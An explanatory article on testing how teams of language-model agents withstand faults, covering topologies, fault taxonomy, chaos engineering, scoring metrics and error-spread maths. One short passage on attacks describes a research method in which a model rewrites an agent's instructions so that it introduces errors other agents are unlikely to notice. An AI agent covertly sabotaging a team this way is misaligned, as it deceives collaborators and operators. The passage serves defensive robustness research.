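# Testing the Robustness of Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems: Partial Failures, Cascades and Recovery

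## How teams of language-model agents work and how they fail

In a multi-agent language-model system, several AI agents divide a task and pass one another instructions, results and evidence. Each agent runs on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text. Developers use these systems for work such as web research, software engineering and office tasks. The AI company Anthropic describes a research system in which a lead agent coordinates an inquiry and delegates parts of it to subagents that work in parallel.

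Dividing the work also makes the agents depend on each other. When one agent fails, or a message between two agents is lost or wrong, other working agents can produce a bad result. Robustness testing means deliberately changing such a system's inputs, breaking its components or damaging its messages, and observing whether it still does its job. Engineers have long tested conventional distributed software this way, but the practice is new for language-model agents, and most of the experiments date from 2025 and 2026.

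### The parts of a system

In an invented example, a user asks a team of four agents which book this year's highest-rated post in an online reading forum recommends. A planner turns the question into a request. A worker opens the forum with a browser tool and collects the recommended book, score, date and link for each of the top posts. A verifier checks that this evidence is complete and fits the question, and a decision agent writes the answer. The forum's top post of all time has 900 votes, dates from last year and recommends Book A. This year's top post has 600 votes and recommends Book B, so the correct answer is Book B. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a team with the same four roles on web, software and office tasks.

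An agent, in this field, is a language model that runs in a loop with a role, a memory and often tools. The model inside it is the backbone model. All four agents may share one backbone and differ only in their instructions. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop down formally. At step $t$, agent $i$ has a history $h_{i,t}$ of its earlier actions and what came back from them, and then

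$$\alpha_{i,t} = \pi_i(h_{i,t}), \qquad o_{i,t} = E(\alpha_{i,t}), \qquad h_{i,t+1} = h_{i,t} \oplus (\alpha_{i,t}, o_{i,t}).$$

The language model supplies the decision function $\pi_i$, which picks an action $\alpha$. The action is a tool call, such as a forum search sorted by score, and consists of the tool's name and its parameters. The environment $E$ then returns an observation $o$, and the system appends the action and the observation to the history.

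The notation shows two weaknesses. A wrong observation stays in the history, where it can influence every later choice. The history can also outgrow the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. The system then truncates the history and loses information, even though no component has failed.

The verifier does not have the worker's history. It receives the worker's findings in a message, which Zhou and colleagues model as a record containing a payload and labels such as the sender, receiver, task and time. The payload is often ordinary prose and is usually much shorter than what the sender read. In an example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, one agent goes through a full order history and the main agent receives only 50 to 100 tokens of it (a token is a word or part of a word). This keeps the main agent's context short, as intended, but the main agent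 has no direct way to notice that the summary left something out.

In some systems, agents write to and read from a shared memory, either as well as sending direct messages or instead of doing so. Many systems also have an orchestrator, a component that directs the others. In Kim and colleagues' scheme, the orchestrator determines how to combine the agents' outputs, whether to overrule an agent, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when to stop.

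### Who sends messages to whom

A system's topology is the pattern of which agents send messages to which. The forum team is a chain, since each agent passes its work to the next. In a fully connected group, every agent can write to every other, and the four would discuss the posts until they agreed. In a supervisor-worker system, one agent hands out subtasks and collects the results, and the workers do not write to each other. In a debate with a judge, one agent would argue for Book A and another for Book B while a third decided between them. A critique loop needs only two agents, one that drafts an answer and one that sends it back with objections.

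These patterns seem to fail in different ways. In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the failure labels of 851 recorded runs across topologies and checked the results against two further sets of runs. Chains tended to lose facts from early stages before they reached the later stages that needed them. In supervised teams, the supervisor's standard for checking work drifted away from what the workers were doing. Peers without a leader waited for each other or confused their roles. Where agents shared a message pool, later readers reinterpreted earlier agents' messages.

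The names of the topologies are a trap. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, call a system "flat" when all communication in it is mutual. For Zhou and colleagues, "Flat" is the chain of the forum example with one addition, a direct branch that carries the worker's evidence past the verifier to the decision agent. "Hierarchical" is no better. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments it means a supervisor who delegates to a worker and gets the evidence back, whereas Huang and colleagues include debate with a judge. (Their own definitions do not quite fit together either: they sketch a hierarchical system as A → (B ↔ C) but define it formally as a tree without cycles, which the mutual link between B and C would violate.)

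| Design | Path of the messages | Huang and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | planner → worker → verifier → decision agent | linear | Sequential | – | layered |
| Chain with a bypass | the chain, plus worker → decision agent | – | Flat | – | – |
| Fully connected group | every agent ↔ every other | flat | – | decentralized | decentralized |
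| Supervisor with workers | supervisor ↔ each worker | – | Hierarchical | centralized | centralized |
| Debate with a judge | debaters ↔ each other, then → judge | hierarchical | – | – | – |
| Critique loop | author ↔ critic | flat (the Camel system) | – | – | – |

Huang and colleagues rank "hierarchical" above "flat" for resilience, while Zhou and colleagues rank "flat" far higher, but the two studies compared different pairs of designs.

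### Fault, error and failure

The terms for what goes wrong are older than language models. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues distinguish failures, errors and faults, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error.

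In the forum team, a single missing field can make the whole system fail. The fault occurs when the connection between the worker and the verifier drops the dates from the evidence message but leaves the titles, scores and links intact. The verifier now holds an incomplete record, which is an error, and compounds it by marking the record as complete and passing it on. It has now failed in the classical sense, because it has delivered incorrect service to the next component. This failure is an external fault for the decision agent, where the same sequence of fault, error and failure begins again. Without dates, the decision agent compares scores and picks the post with 900 votes. The system as a whole fails when the user reads "Book A".

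According to Avižienis and colleagues, whether an error becomes a failure depends on the redundancy in the system and on whether anything ever uses the faulty part of the state. In this example, a second copy of the dates, sent by another route, could have kept the answer correct. The answer would also have been correct, even without the dates, if the top post of all time had been from this year.

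Zhou and colleagues traced a real run of this kind on a task set in a copy of the forum site Reddit. They removed three required evidence fields from the worker's message and left the rest readable. The verifier accepted the message, although the task's rules required it to be rejected, and the log contains no sign of detection or repair. The final answer's text was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the task also required the expected evidence to support it. Whether a run fails therefore always depends on the specification, and this one would have satisfied a reader who only wanted a book title but not an auditor.

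This can happen without an injected fault. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which the later stages of a chain committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had supplied any substantive evidence.

The classical term "silent failure" has taken on nearly the opposite meaning in research on language-model agents. Avižienis and colleagues use it for a system that delivers nothing at all. In agent research, it means that a system carries on and delivers a bad result with no immediate signal that anything is wrong, which would be an "unsignaled failure" in the older terminology.

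### Why natural-language messages fail differently

Conventional distributed software also loses, delays and garbles messages, and engineers have built defences against these faults. Checksums expose damaged data, timers and retransmission deal with loss, and a strict message format lets the receiving program reject a record that lacks a required field. These defences protect a message's delivery and form much more than its meaning, where most of the problems in a team of language-model agents can arise. If the worker writes "the top post recommends Book A" and leaves out that the post is from last year, every byte still arrives as sent. A format check would catch a missing date field but not a wrong date.

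The receiving agent also has to interpret what it gets. According to *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the state of a conventional system consists of well-defined variables, while the state of a team of language-model agents consists of the meaning of a conversation, so failures tend to appear as misreadings, invented facts or drifting arguments and seldom as crashes. Liu and colleagues describe a team that was building a command-line tool for transferring files. The reviewing agent asked for support for interrupted transfers and a check on incomplete files, and this request was available to the testing agent in the shared message pool. The testing agent instead added tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the next review accepted them as correct. No message had been lost, and the last few lines of the exchange read smoothly on their own.

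A language model's freedom to interpret messages can also help. If evidence arrives without dates, a model may detect that they are missing and request them, while a fixed program does whatever its code prescribes. The model's response can vary from run to run, however. Jia and colleagues point out that a slight change to a prompt or message can change the outcome greatly, and that a success may come from a robust design or just a lucky retry. A single run is therefore weak evidence, and researchers usually repeat each test.

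The cause is also hard to infer from the symptom, because the verifier receives the same incomplete message whether a connection broke, the worker's history overflowed, or the worker's model did not write down the dates. Jia and colleagues would class the last two as faults inside an agent rather than between agents.

### Partial failure, cascade, graceful degradation and recovery

In a partial failure some components fail while the others keep running. Suppose the forum site stops responding and the worker returns nothing. The planner, the verifier and the decision agent are all still up, and each of them can still produce fluent text, which is exactly the difficulty: the system looks alive. (Avižienis and colleagues use "partial failure" slightly differently, for a system that has lost some of its functions and still offers the rest.)

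The result may be a cascade, in which an error in one component causes errors in those that depend on it. In the version with the missing dates, the verifier's wrong approval led to the decision agent's wrong choice. If the team then stores "Book A" in a shared memory, and the planner uses that entry when the user asks for other books by the same author, the error spreads to a question that the original fault did not directly affect. Kim and colleagues contrast chains of actions, where mistakes build on earlier mistakes, with voting on self-contained questions, where separate answers can correct each other.

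A better outcome is graceful degradation, in which the system loses quality or scope in proportion to the damage and tells the user about the loss. For example, the decision agent might give a true but incomplete answer by saying that the two highest-rated posts recommend Book A and Book B, and that it could not confirm which of them is from this year.

Recovery is more demanding, because the system has to return to a correct state. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, describe three ways to clear an error. Rollback returns the system to a state saved before the error, so the team would discard the verifier's approval and resume from the worker's original message. Compensation corrects the error using spare information the system already holds, such as a second copy of the dates that reached the decision agent by a bypass. Rollforward moves the system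 to a new state without detected errors, so the worker would visit the forum again and the team would continue from fresh evidence. Full recovery, as they define it, also includes dealing with the fault, for example by routing messages around the bad connection. Otherwise the same error may recur on the next question.

A system can keep running without having recovered. If the decision agent receives no evidence and answers from what its backbone model learned in training, the run finishes on time and may even name Book B, but the system's state is as wrong as before.

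Spare components help only to the extent that they fail independently. Avižienis and colleagues note that identical copies protect well against random hardware failures but poorly against a design flaw that every copy shares. A verifier with the same underlying model as the worker is probably vulnerable to such shared flaws, since both may misread the same sentence in the same way.

### Accidents and attacks

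Everything in the forum example happened by accident. The classical taxonomy separates such nonmalicious faults from malicious ones, and defines an attack as a malicious fault from outside the system. The difference matters to the people who run these systems because an attacker chooses the most harmful fault and hides it.

Experiments do not always separate accidental faults from malicious behavior. Huang and colleagues simulate "clumsy or even malicious" agents by the same means. In one of their methods, a language model rewrites an agent's instructions so that it keeps doing its job but introduces errors that the other agents are unlikely to notice. Accidental errors are not designed to escape notice, so results from this kind of test are best read as roughly a worst case for accidents. They are not a strict upper limit, because Huang and colleagues corrupted only one agent at a time,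 and an ordinary outage of a backbone model shared by all the agents would affect every one of them at once.

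## How a robustness test is designed and scored

A robustness test runs the same team of language-model agents on the same tasks with and without a fault and compares the results. The main difficulty is making the comparison fair, because even without a fault the team can fail a task it solved before.

### Fault injection and chaos engineering

Researchers in dependable computing were deliberately injecting faults by 1990, when Jean Arlat and colleagues published a methodology for it. Zhou and colleagues recount that early tools imitated hardware faults in the processor and memory, and later ones made calls between programs fail. Injection lets researchers repeat many faults that are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for.

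Netflix applied the idea to its live service. Its program Chaos Monkey shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes the general method as an experiment. Engineers choose a measurable output that indicates normal behavior, the "steady state", and hypothesize that it will continue in both a control group and an experimental group. They then introduce a realistic event, such as a server crash, in the experimental group and try to disprove the hypothesis by looking for a difference in the steady state between the two groups.

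One example is a test of the service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching. The test makes every request to this service fail for a small share of users, so their videos start from the beginning. If these users and an unaffected comparison group still start about the same number of streams per second, the fallback works.

Counting completed tasks is not enough for agents, because a team that wrongly answers "Book A" has still completed a task. The steady state has to include correctness, which requires knowing the right answers in advance. This is probably one reason researchers mostly test agent teams on benchmark tasks and not on live traffic.

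*Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, 2025) is a plan for a doctoral project that would adapt chaos engineering to language-model teams. It lists faults to simulate, including failed agents and delayed messages, and quantities to record, including response time, error rate, fault detection rate, and processor and memory use. Owotogbe would first run experiments in isolated environments, then work with the professional services company Deloitte to study whether such tests can help certify industrial systems. When the paper was written, Owotogbe had finished only a literature review. The paper reports no experiments and gives no formulas for its measures. The project is expected to finish in December 2028.

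Other researchers have since run similar tests. *MA-Mesh* (2026), for instance, uses chaos scenarios that stop agents mid-task or disturb their prompts, inputs or outputs.

### The steps of a test

The forum team from the previous section can serve as the system under test. The tester first defines success, which here means answering "Book B" with evidence that includes the date. Where possible, a program should check this. In *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026), a benchmark for single agents that use tools, the program inspects the state that the agent leaves behind. For example, a flight booking succeeds if the reservation is confirmed and has the right passenger's name, whatever the agent wrote about it.

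The next step is to state a hypothesis, such as "if the dates are missing from the worker's message, the verifier will ask for them again, and success will fall by at most five points". Including the mechanism as well as the number is useful because success may hold up even if the verifier never asks for the dates. In that case, something else prevented the failure, and it may not be present next time.

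The tester now specifies what the fault does, where and when it occurs, and how long it lasts. Duration is easy to overlook. Gupta draws a fault for each tool call with a set probability and distinguishes faults that a retry can clear, such as a brief timeout, from those it cannot, such as a suspended account. In *MA-Mesh*, one kind of prompt damage applies to every model call that an affected agent makes. A team that can only retry may cope well with brief timeouts but poorly with persistent damage.

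Clean and faulted runs must use the same task, instructions, models and tools, and differ only in the fault. The clean run should also pass through the same interception software, set to change nothing, as Zhou and colleagues did in their study of communication faults. Otherwise a bug or delay in that software would look like an effect of the fault.

After the run, the tester checks that the fault arrived. Zhou and colleagues scheduled 16,200 faulted runs for their main comparison and excluded the 318 that never received the fault. Any successes in those runs, if counted, would have made the teams look more robust than they were. The tester then traces the fault's effects, scores the result and repeats the whole procedure.

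### Tracing a fault through a run

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that records runs and injects faults. It builds on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. The tool records each operation as a span. A span for the whole session contains spans for the phases of the work, each agent's steps, the messages sent and received, the tool calls and the model calls. A message span holds the sender, the receiver, the message's ID, a short preview and a hash, a fingerprint computed from the content.

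The tool can delay, drop or shorten a message. It can also make a tool call time out or return a malformed response, or make a model call fail with a network error or a rate limit (a provider's refusal to serve requests that come too fast). The affected span stays in its usual place in the record, with labels for the fault type and the rule that triggered it. In the forum example, the tester would find the labelled message from the worker, then read the verifier's next step to see whether it requested the dates. The tool has no built-in fault that swaps a correct date for a wrong one, but users can add their own faults.

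llmmas-otel does not yet compare two traces or rank likely causes, so users have to inspect the traces themselves. Exact comparison would not work anyway, because two clean runs also differ. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), agents that repeated a task kept to the same sequence of tools fairly well (a mean consistency score of 0.87) but varied more in details such as search queries and date formats (0.69). A change in the order of steps is therefore a better sign of a fault's effect than a change in wording.

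### Scoring a single fault

Suppose a team attempts 100 tasks, once clean and once with the fault. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Succeeds under the fault | Fails under the fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds clean | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Fails clean | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Write $c_i = 1$ if task $i$ succeeds in the clean run and $c_i = 0$ if it fails, and define $f_i$ in the same way for the faulted run. The drop in success rate over $n$ tasks is

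$$\text{drop} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - f_i) = \frac{80 - 50}{100} = 30 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The drop depends on how good the team was to begin with. A team that solves only 10 of the 100 tasks cannot drop by more than 10 points, however fragile it is. Clean-conditional loss, which comes from Zhou and colleagues' study, avoids this by considering only the tasks that succeeded clean:

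$$L_{\text{clean}} = \frac{\#\{c_i = 1,\ f_i = 0\}}{\#\{c_i = 1\}} = \frac{32}{80} = 40\%.$$

The robustness score is the other side of the same fraction. Jia and colleagues define it in MAS-FIRE as the share of originally successful tasks that remain solvable under the fault:

$$RS = \frac{\#\{c_i = 1,\ f_i = 1\}}{\#\{c_i = 1\}} = \frac{48}{80} = 60\%.$$

(Their formula describes the numerator only as the number of tasks completed under the fault. Anyone who took that literally would include the 2 extra successes and get 62.5%.)

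Now the team runs the 80 successful tasks again with no fault, and 6 of them fail. This 7.5% loss comes from ordinary run-to-run variation, since some of the 80 successes were lucky. That leaves roughly 32.5 of the 40 percentage points attributable to the fault. In a second clean run, the system would probably also solve a few of the 20 tasks that failed the first time, but clean-conditional loss excludes those gains. It can therefore show a loss between two clean runs even when the overall success rate has not changed.

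None of these figures shows what happened between the fault and the result. For that, Jia and colleagues use three process measures. Suppose that in 60 of the 100 faulted runs the team detects something wrong and responds, that the response repairs the immediate damage in 45 of those runs, and that 36 of the 60 end in success. Then

$$\text{detection} = \frac{60}{100} = 60\%, \qquad \text{local repair} = \frac{45}{60} = 75\%, \qquad \text{final success after detection} = \frac{36}{60} = 60\%.$$

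The gap between 75% and 60% indicates that fixing the immediate error was not always enough, perhaps because other agents had already used the bad information. The detection rate is easy to inflate, because a verifier that asks for all evidence twice on every task would appear to detect every missing date. Testers should therefore also report how often the team responds in clean runs, when there is nothing to detect.

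In the other 40 faulted runs the team does not respond. Of these, 14 succeed anyway, 6 stop at once with an error message, and 20 fail silently. There are two ways to turn the silent failures into a rate:

$$\frac{\text{silent failures}}{\text{all failures}} = \frac{20}{50} = 40\%, \qquad \frac{\text{silent failures}}{\text{all faulted runs}} = \frac{20}{100} = 20\%.$$

Zhou and colleagues report silent failures both as a share of failures (20.7%) and as a share of faulted runs (15.6%), counting only runs with complete detection records. The share of failures can mislead because it can rise when a team of agents improves. If a new retry rule turned the 6 crashes into successes, silent failures would rise from 40% of all failures (20 of 50) to 45% (20 of 44), even though their number stayed the same.

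### Degradation, recovery time and cost

Pass/fail scoring is too coarse to measure graceful degradation, because it counts an honest but incomplete answer as a failure, just like a confident "Book A". Partial credit scores each result between 0 and 1, so the honest incomplete answer might get 0.5. The test designer has to decide what such an answer is worth, and should do so before seeing the results.

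Another approach is to vary the strength of the fault and plot performance against it. If $P(\lambda)$ is the success rate at fault intensity $\lambda$, the normalized area under the curve is

$$A = \frac{1}{\lambda_{\max}}\int_0^{\lambda_{\max}} \frac{P(\lambda)}{P(0)}\, d\lambda.$$

The score is the area under the curve of success rate against fault intensity, divided by the area if success stayed at its fault-free level, so a team that the fault does not affect scores 1. Suppose one team's success rate is 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% as the share of failing tool calls rises from 0 to 10%, 20% and 30%, while another team's is 80%, 80%, 80% and 20%. With straight lines between the points, the teams score 0.81 and 0.875. The second team scores higher even though it collapses at 30%, so reports need to show the curve along with the score, or at least the intensity at which performance falls below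 an acceptable level.

Gupta extends the curve to a surface $R(k, \varepsilon, \lambda)$, the probability that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed when the wording of the task changes with intensity $\varepsilon$ and tool calls fail with intensity $\lambda$. The volume under the surface is meant to summarize an agent's reliability, and Gupta reports 0.900 for a simple agent design and 0.875 for one in which the agent reflects on its failures. The definition integrates over both intensities from 0 to 1, but the experiments went no higher than 0.2, so these figures are presumably averages over the tested settings.

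Speed of recovery has its own classical measure, the mean time to recovery, which Or (2025), in *MTTR-A*, adapted to agents. If fault $j$ comes to light at time $t_f^{(j)}$ and the team is working coherently again at $t_r^{(j)}$, then over $M$ faults

$$\text{MTTR-A} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(t_r^{(j)} - t_f^{(j)}\right).$$

A few long waits, such as those for a human's approval, can dominate the mean, so Or also recommends the median. Each recovery time splits into time to detect the fault, time to decide on a response and time to carry it out.

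This split does not fit the definition, which starts timing when the system detects the fault and so excludes the time taken to detect it. In a fault-injection test, the experimenter knows when the fault was introduced and can start timing then. In ordinary operation, nobody knows when the fault began, and the average omits silent failures, which the system never detects. Or's measure also ignores whether the answer is correct, so a quick return to confident but wrong work would count as a good recovery. The published demonstration used 200 runs with simulated drift in the agents' reasoning.

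Recovery also takes extra work. In Gupta's tests, each fault led to 1.2 additional tool calls for the simple agent and 1.8 for the reflecting one. The reflecting agent also recovered from fewer faults (67%, against 81% for the simple agent). Seyedghorban and colleagues measure the extra time, using a ratio they call "amplification": the extra running time that a fault causes, divided by the delay they injected. They delayed one message by one second and ran 30 programming tasks five times in each condition. The mean amplification was 1.3 in a small two-agent demonstration and 59 in ChatDev, a larger team that designs, writes and tests programs. The median for ChatDev was 6.6.

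Seyedghorban and colleagues interpret the ChatDev result as a small delay cascading through many later steps, but ordinary variation between runs could explain much of it. A one-second pause does not change the content of any message. If a run happens to last a minute longer because the agents exchanged more messages, dividing that minute by the one-second delay gives an amplification of 60. The gap between the mean and the median suggests that a few runs were very long. Comparing clean runs with each other would show how much amplification appears without a delay, but the paper does not include this comparison.

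### Repetition, pairing and resampling

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much results vary when the same test is repeated. They ran three models in two software frameworks and at two temperature settings (temperature controls how random the choice of each word is). Each of the 12 combinations attempted 500 programming tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. Within each combination, the highest and lowest of the ten success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes chance, did not reduce this variation. The study tested only single agents on one benchmark, but a team of agents makes more model calls, and there is little reason to expect its results to vary less.

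Repeated runs also show how dependable a success is. If task $i$ succeeds in $s_i$ of $m$ runs, the estimated probability that $k$ attempts all succeed, averaged over $N$ tasks, is

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\binom{s_i}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}.$$

In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, one agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time.

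This quantity also predicts the clean-conditional loss when there is no fault. A task that succeeded once fails the next time with an average probability of

$$1 - \frac{\text{pass}^{\wedge}2}{\text{pass}^{\wedge}1},$$

which in the invented example is 1 − 74/80, or 7.5%. Gupta's simple agent succeeded in 87.5% of single attempts at travel booking with no injected faults, and on both of two attempts in 75%, which gives a loss of about 14% with nothing broken. With around five travel tasks in the benchmark, this probably comes down to one or two failed runs. Studies that take their baseline from one clean run per task, as Jia and colleagues did, count this sort of variation as damage from the fault.

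Pairing the runs by task removes the differences in difficulty between tasks. In the example, the evidence for an effect is that 32 tasks changed from success to failure and only 2 changed the other way. However, paired runs may differ even before the fault occurs. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs often diverge within the first few percent of their text. Where the software allows it, replaying a recorded run up to the fault would keep the two runs identical until then.

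Repetitions of the same task are not independent evidence. Three runs on each of 100 tasks yield 300 results but cover only 100 tasks. If one task is unusually sensitive to the fault, all three of its runs will probably show it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which two configurations each attempted five tasks three times. Averaging the repeats left five pairs. The difference between the configurations was 0.0035, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074, so it could have been due to chance.

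With more tasks, researchers can resample them. A task-clustered bootstrap draws 100 tasks at random from the 100, allowing repeats. It keeps all the runs of each task together and recalculates the loss. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Zhou and colleagues used 10,000 draws. They also used a sign-flip test, which randomly swaps the clean and faulted labels within each task and recalculates the average difference. If these swaps rarely produce a difference as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for it.

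In the invented example, a simple calculation gives an interval of about 29% to 51% for the 40% loss. Eighty tasks are enough to show that the fault does harm, but not to rank this team against one that loses 45%. A test that finds no significant loss has the same uncertainty, so the tester can claim robustness only if the interval excludes any loss large enough to matter. The hypothesis should therefore state the smallest loss that matters as a number.

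Whether to spend money on more repetitions or more tasks depends on where the variation comes from. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting the intraclass correlation, the share of total variation that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. If it is high, extra repetitions add little and the money is better spent on new tasks. Testing many faults also raises the risk of false alarms. If no fault has any effect, 15 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold still have a 54% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Zhou and colleagues corrected for this with Holm's method, which applies the strictest threshold to the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the rest.

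### When a model is the judge

Many tasks have no end state that a program can check, so researchers use another language model to grade the result or label the agents' behavior. This judge's mistakes do not cancel out when runs with and without a fault are compared. In the example, 80 of 100 runs succeed without the fault and 50 succeed with it. If the judge accepts 95% of correct results and 10% of wrong ones, it would count on average 78 successes without the fault (76 correct results and 2 wrong ones) and 52.5 with it. The measured drop would be 25.5 points instead of 30.

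The error grows if the fault, such as a missing date, produces wrong answers that look right. If the judge accepts 30% of the wrong results in the faulted runs, it counts 62.5 successes, and the measured drop is only 15.5 points, about half the true one. A tester should therefore check the judge against human labels separately for clean and faulted runs.

Jia and colleagues had GPT-5 label how agents responded to faults and compared a sample of its labels with human labels. Agreement was very high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But this is one overall figure, and GPT-5 was also the backbone model in half of the configurations they tested. Agreement could be lower for those runs, because GPT-5 may overlook the same problems as a labeller that it overlooks as an agent.

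### What vendors recommend

Companies that sell or distribute agent software also publish instructions for testing it. These instructions show what operators are told to do, but they are not evidence that the advice works.

In *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, AWS asks operators to write down, for each failure scenario, which fallback should activate, how much loss of capability is acceptable and how long recovery may take. It recommends running fault-injection experiments at least monthly, outside the live system, and blocking the release of new versions that fail. Every quarter, staff should also practise responding to deliberately induced failures. AWS offers no data to support these intervals, and it recommends its own testing products.

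AWS's companion page, *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components*, adds faults that rarely appear in research benchmarks. An approval may arrive late, another department may change its data format, or a later system may reject the agents' output. Every component still responds in these cases, so ordinary monitoring shows a healthy system. AWS also advises turning each production incident into a permanent test.

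Strands Agents' *Chaos Testing*, a set of instructions that accompanies a toolkit for building agents, describes a procedure closer to an experiment. Testers run a baseline with no fault, then single tool failures, then several at once. They also raise the share of corrupted data from 0 to 100% to see whether performance declines gradually or abruptly. The toolkit scores how much of the goal the agent achieved, how sensibly it tried to recover and how clearly it told the user about the failure. The last two scores are 0.5 when no failure occurred, but 0.5 can also mean a barely adequate response, so users have to read the judge's reasons to tell the difference. The instructions also recommend comparing token use with the baseline, since a sharp rise suggests endless retries and a sharp fall suggests that the agent gave up early.

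Neither company's instructions specify how many times to repeat a test, which is a serious gap for a release gate. If the scores of identical coding agents can differ by 2 to 6 points between runs, a rule that blocks any version scoring 3 points lower on a single run will sometimes block a harmless change and sometimes allow a damaging one.

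## Mathematical models of error spread

Equations can give the success rate of a hundred-step chain or a nine-agent vote without a test run. The results are valid only when the agents meet the equations' assumptions, and language-model agents often do not.

### A chain of steps

Suppose a task has $N$ steps, all of them have to be correct, each is correct with probability $p$, and no step's outcome affects another's. The whole chain then succeeds with probability $p^N$. For 100 steps at 99%, this is

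$$0.99^{100} = 36.6\%.$$

Success drops below one half at 69 steps. Now add a checker after every step that catches 90% of the errors and repairs all those it catches. The error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chain succeeds far more often:

$$0.999^{100} = 90.5\%.$$

Independence matters a great deal here. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives bounds for a chain that hold however the errors depend on each other:

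$$1 - \sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i) \;\le\; P(\text{success}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i.$$

If each of 100 steps is correct 99% of the time, the chain's success rate can be anywhere from 0% to 99%. It is 99% if all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs, for example because the backbone model was down, and 0% if exactly one step goes wrong in every run. One can therefore predict very little about a long chain from its per-step error rate without also knowing how the errors cluster. For a given error rate, shared causes usually make a chain more reliable, since they concentrate the errors in fewer runs, but they usually make a vote less reliable.

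Error rates can also change during a task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models, including larger ones, make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes. These further mistakes make it harder for a team to recover from the first one, though they make no difference in a chain where one error is already fatal. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), by contrast, the error rate per step on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle stayed stable as the number of disks grew. For an even chance of a million correct steps in a row, a stable rate must still be no higher than about 7 in 10 million.

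Most tasks are less uniform than a disk puzzle. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a few key tokens carry most of the risk in a single model's output, and the same reasoning applies to steps. If 10 of 100 steps each have a 10% error rate and the other 90 never fail, the average error rate is still 1% and the chain succeeds 34.9% of the time, about the same as with uniform errors. Over 1,000 steps, success falls to 0.004% with uniform errors, but only to 12% if the longer task has just 20 hard steps, each with a 10% error rate.

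The formula $p^N$ also treats a run as failed from its first error, although a team may later notice the error and correct it. There is some evidence that teams often fail to do so. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but no response removed the error in any run. Since the sample contains only failed runs, it cannot show how often teams correct their errors.

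The checker in the calculation never rejects a correct result. If it rejected 1% of correct results and replaced them with wrong ones, the error rate per step would be 1.09%, and the chain would succeed 33.4% of the time, less often than with no checker.

A safer design responds to a rejection with a fresh attempt. Let $a$ be the share of correct results that the checker accepts and $b$ the share of wrong results that it accepts. Aksu derives from Bayes' rule that an accepted result is correct with probability $q$, where

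$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{a}{b}.$$

With $p = 0.99$, $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.10$, a chain in which the checker has accepted every step is correct 89.9% of the time. Wrongly rejecting 5% of good results therefore barely reduces accuracy, but it does require more attempts. A team that stops at the first rejection would reach step 100 in only 0.2% of runs. Allowing one retry per step raises this to 71%, and allowing two raises it to 98%.

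The rule holds only if the checker's errors are unrelated to the worker's, given whether the result is correct. This is unlikely if the two share a backbone model.

### Voting

Instead of checking one answer, a team can collect several and take the majority. Three independent agents that are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 89.6\%.$$

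According to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as voters are added, if each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent.

Now suppose that all the agents fail together on 10% of tasks, perhaps because the source they all consult is wrong. Each still averages 80%, so on the remaining tasks each is right with probability 8/9. Three agents then reach

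$$0.9\left[\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^3 + 3\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^2\tfrac{1}{9}\right] = 86.9\%,$$

and no number of agents can exceed 90%.

| Voters | Independent errors | Joint failure on 10% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Limit | 100% | 90% |

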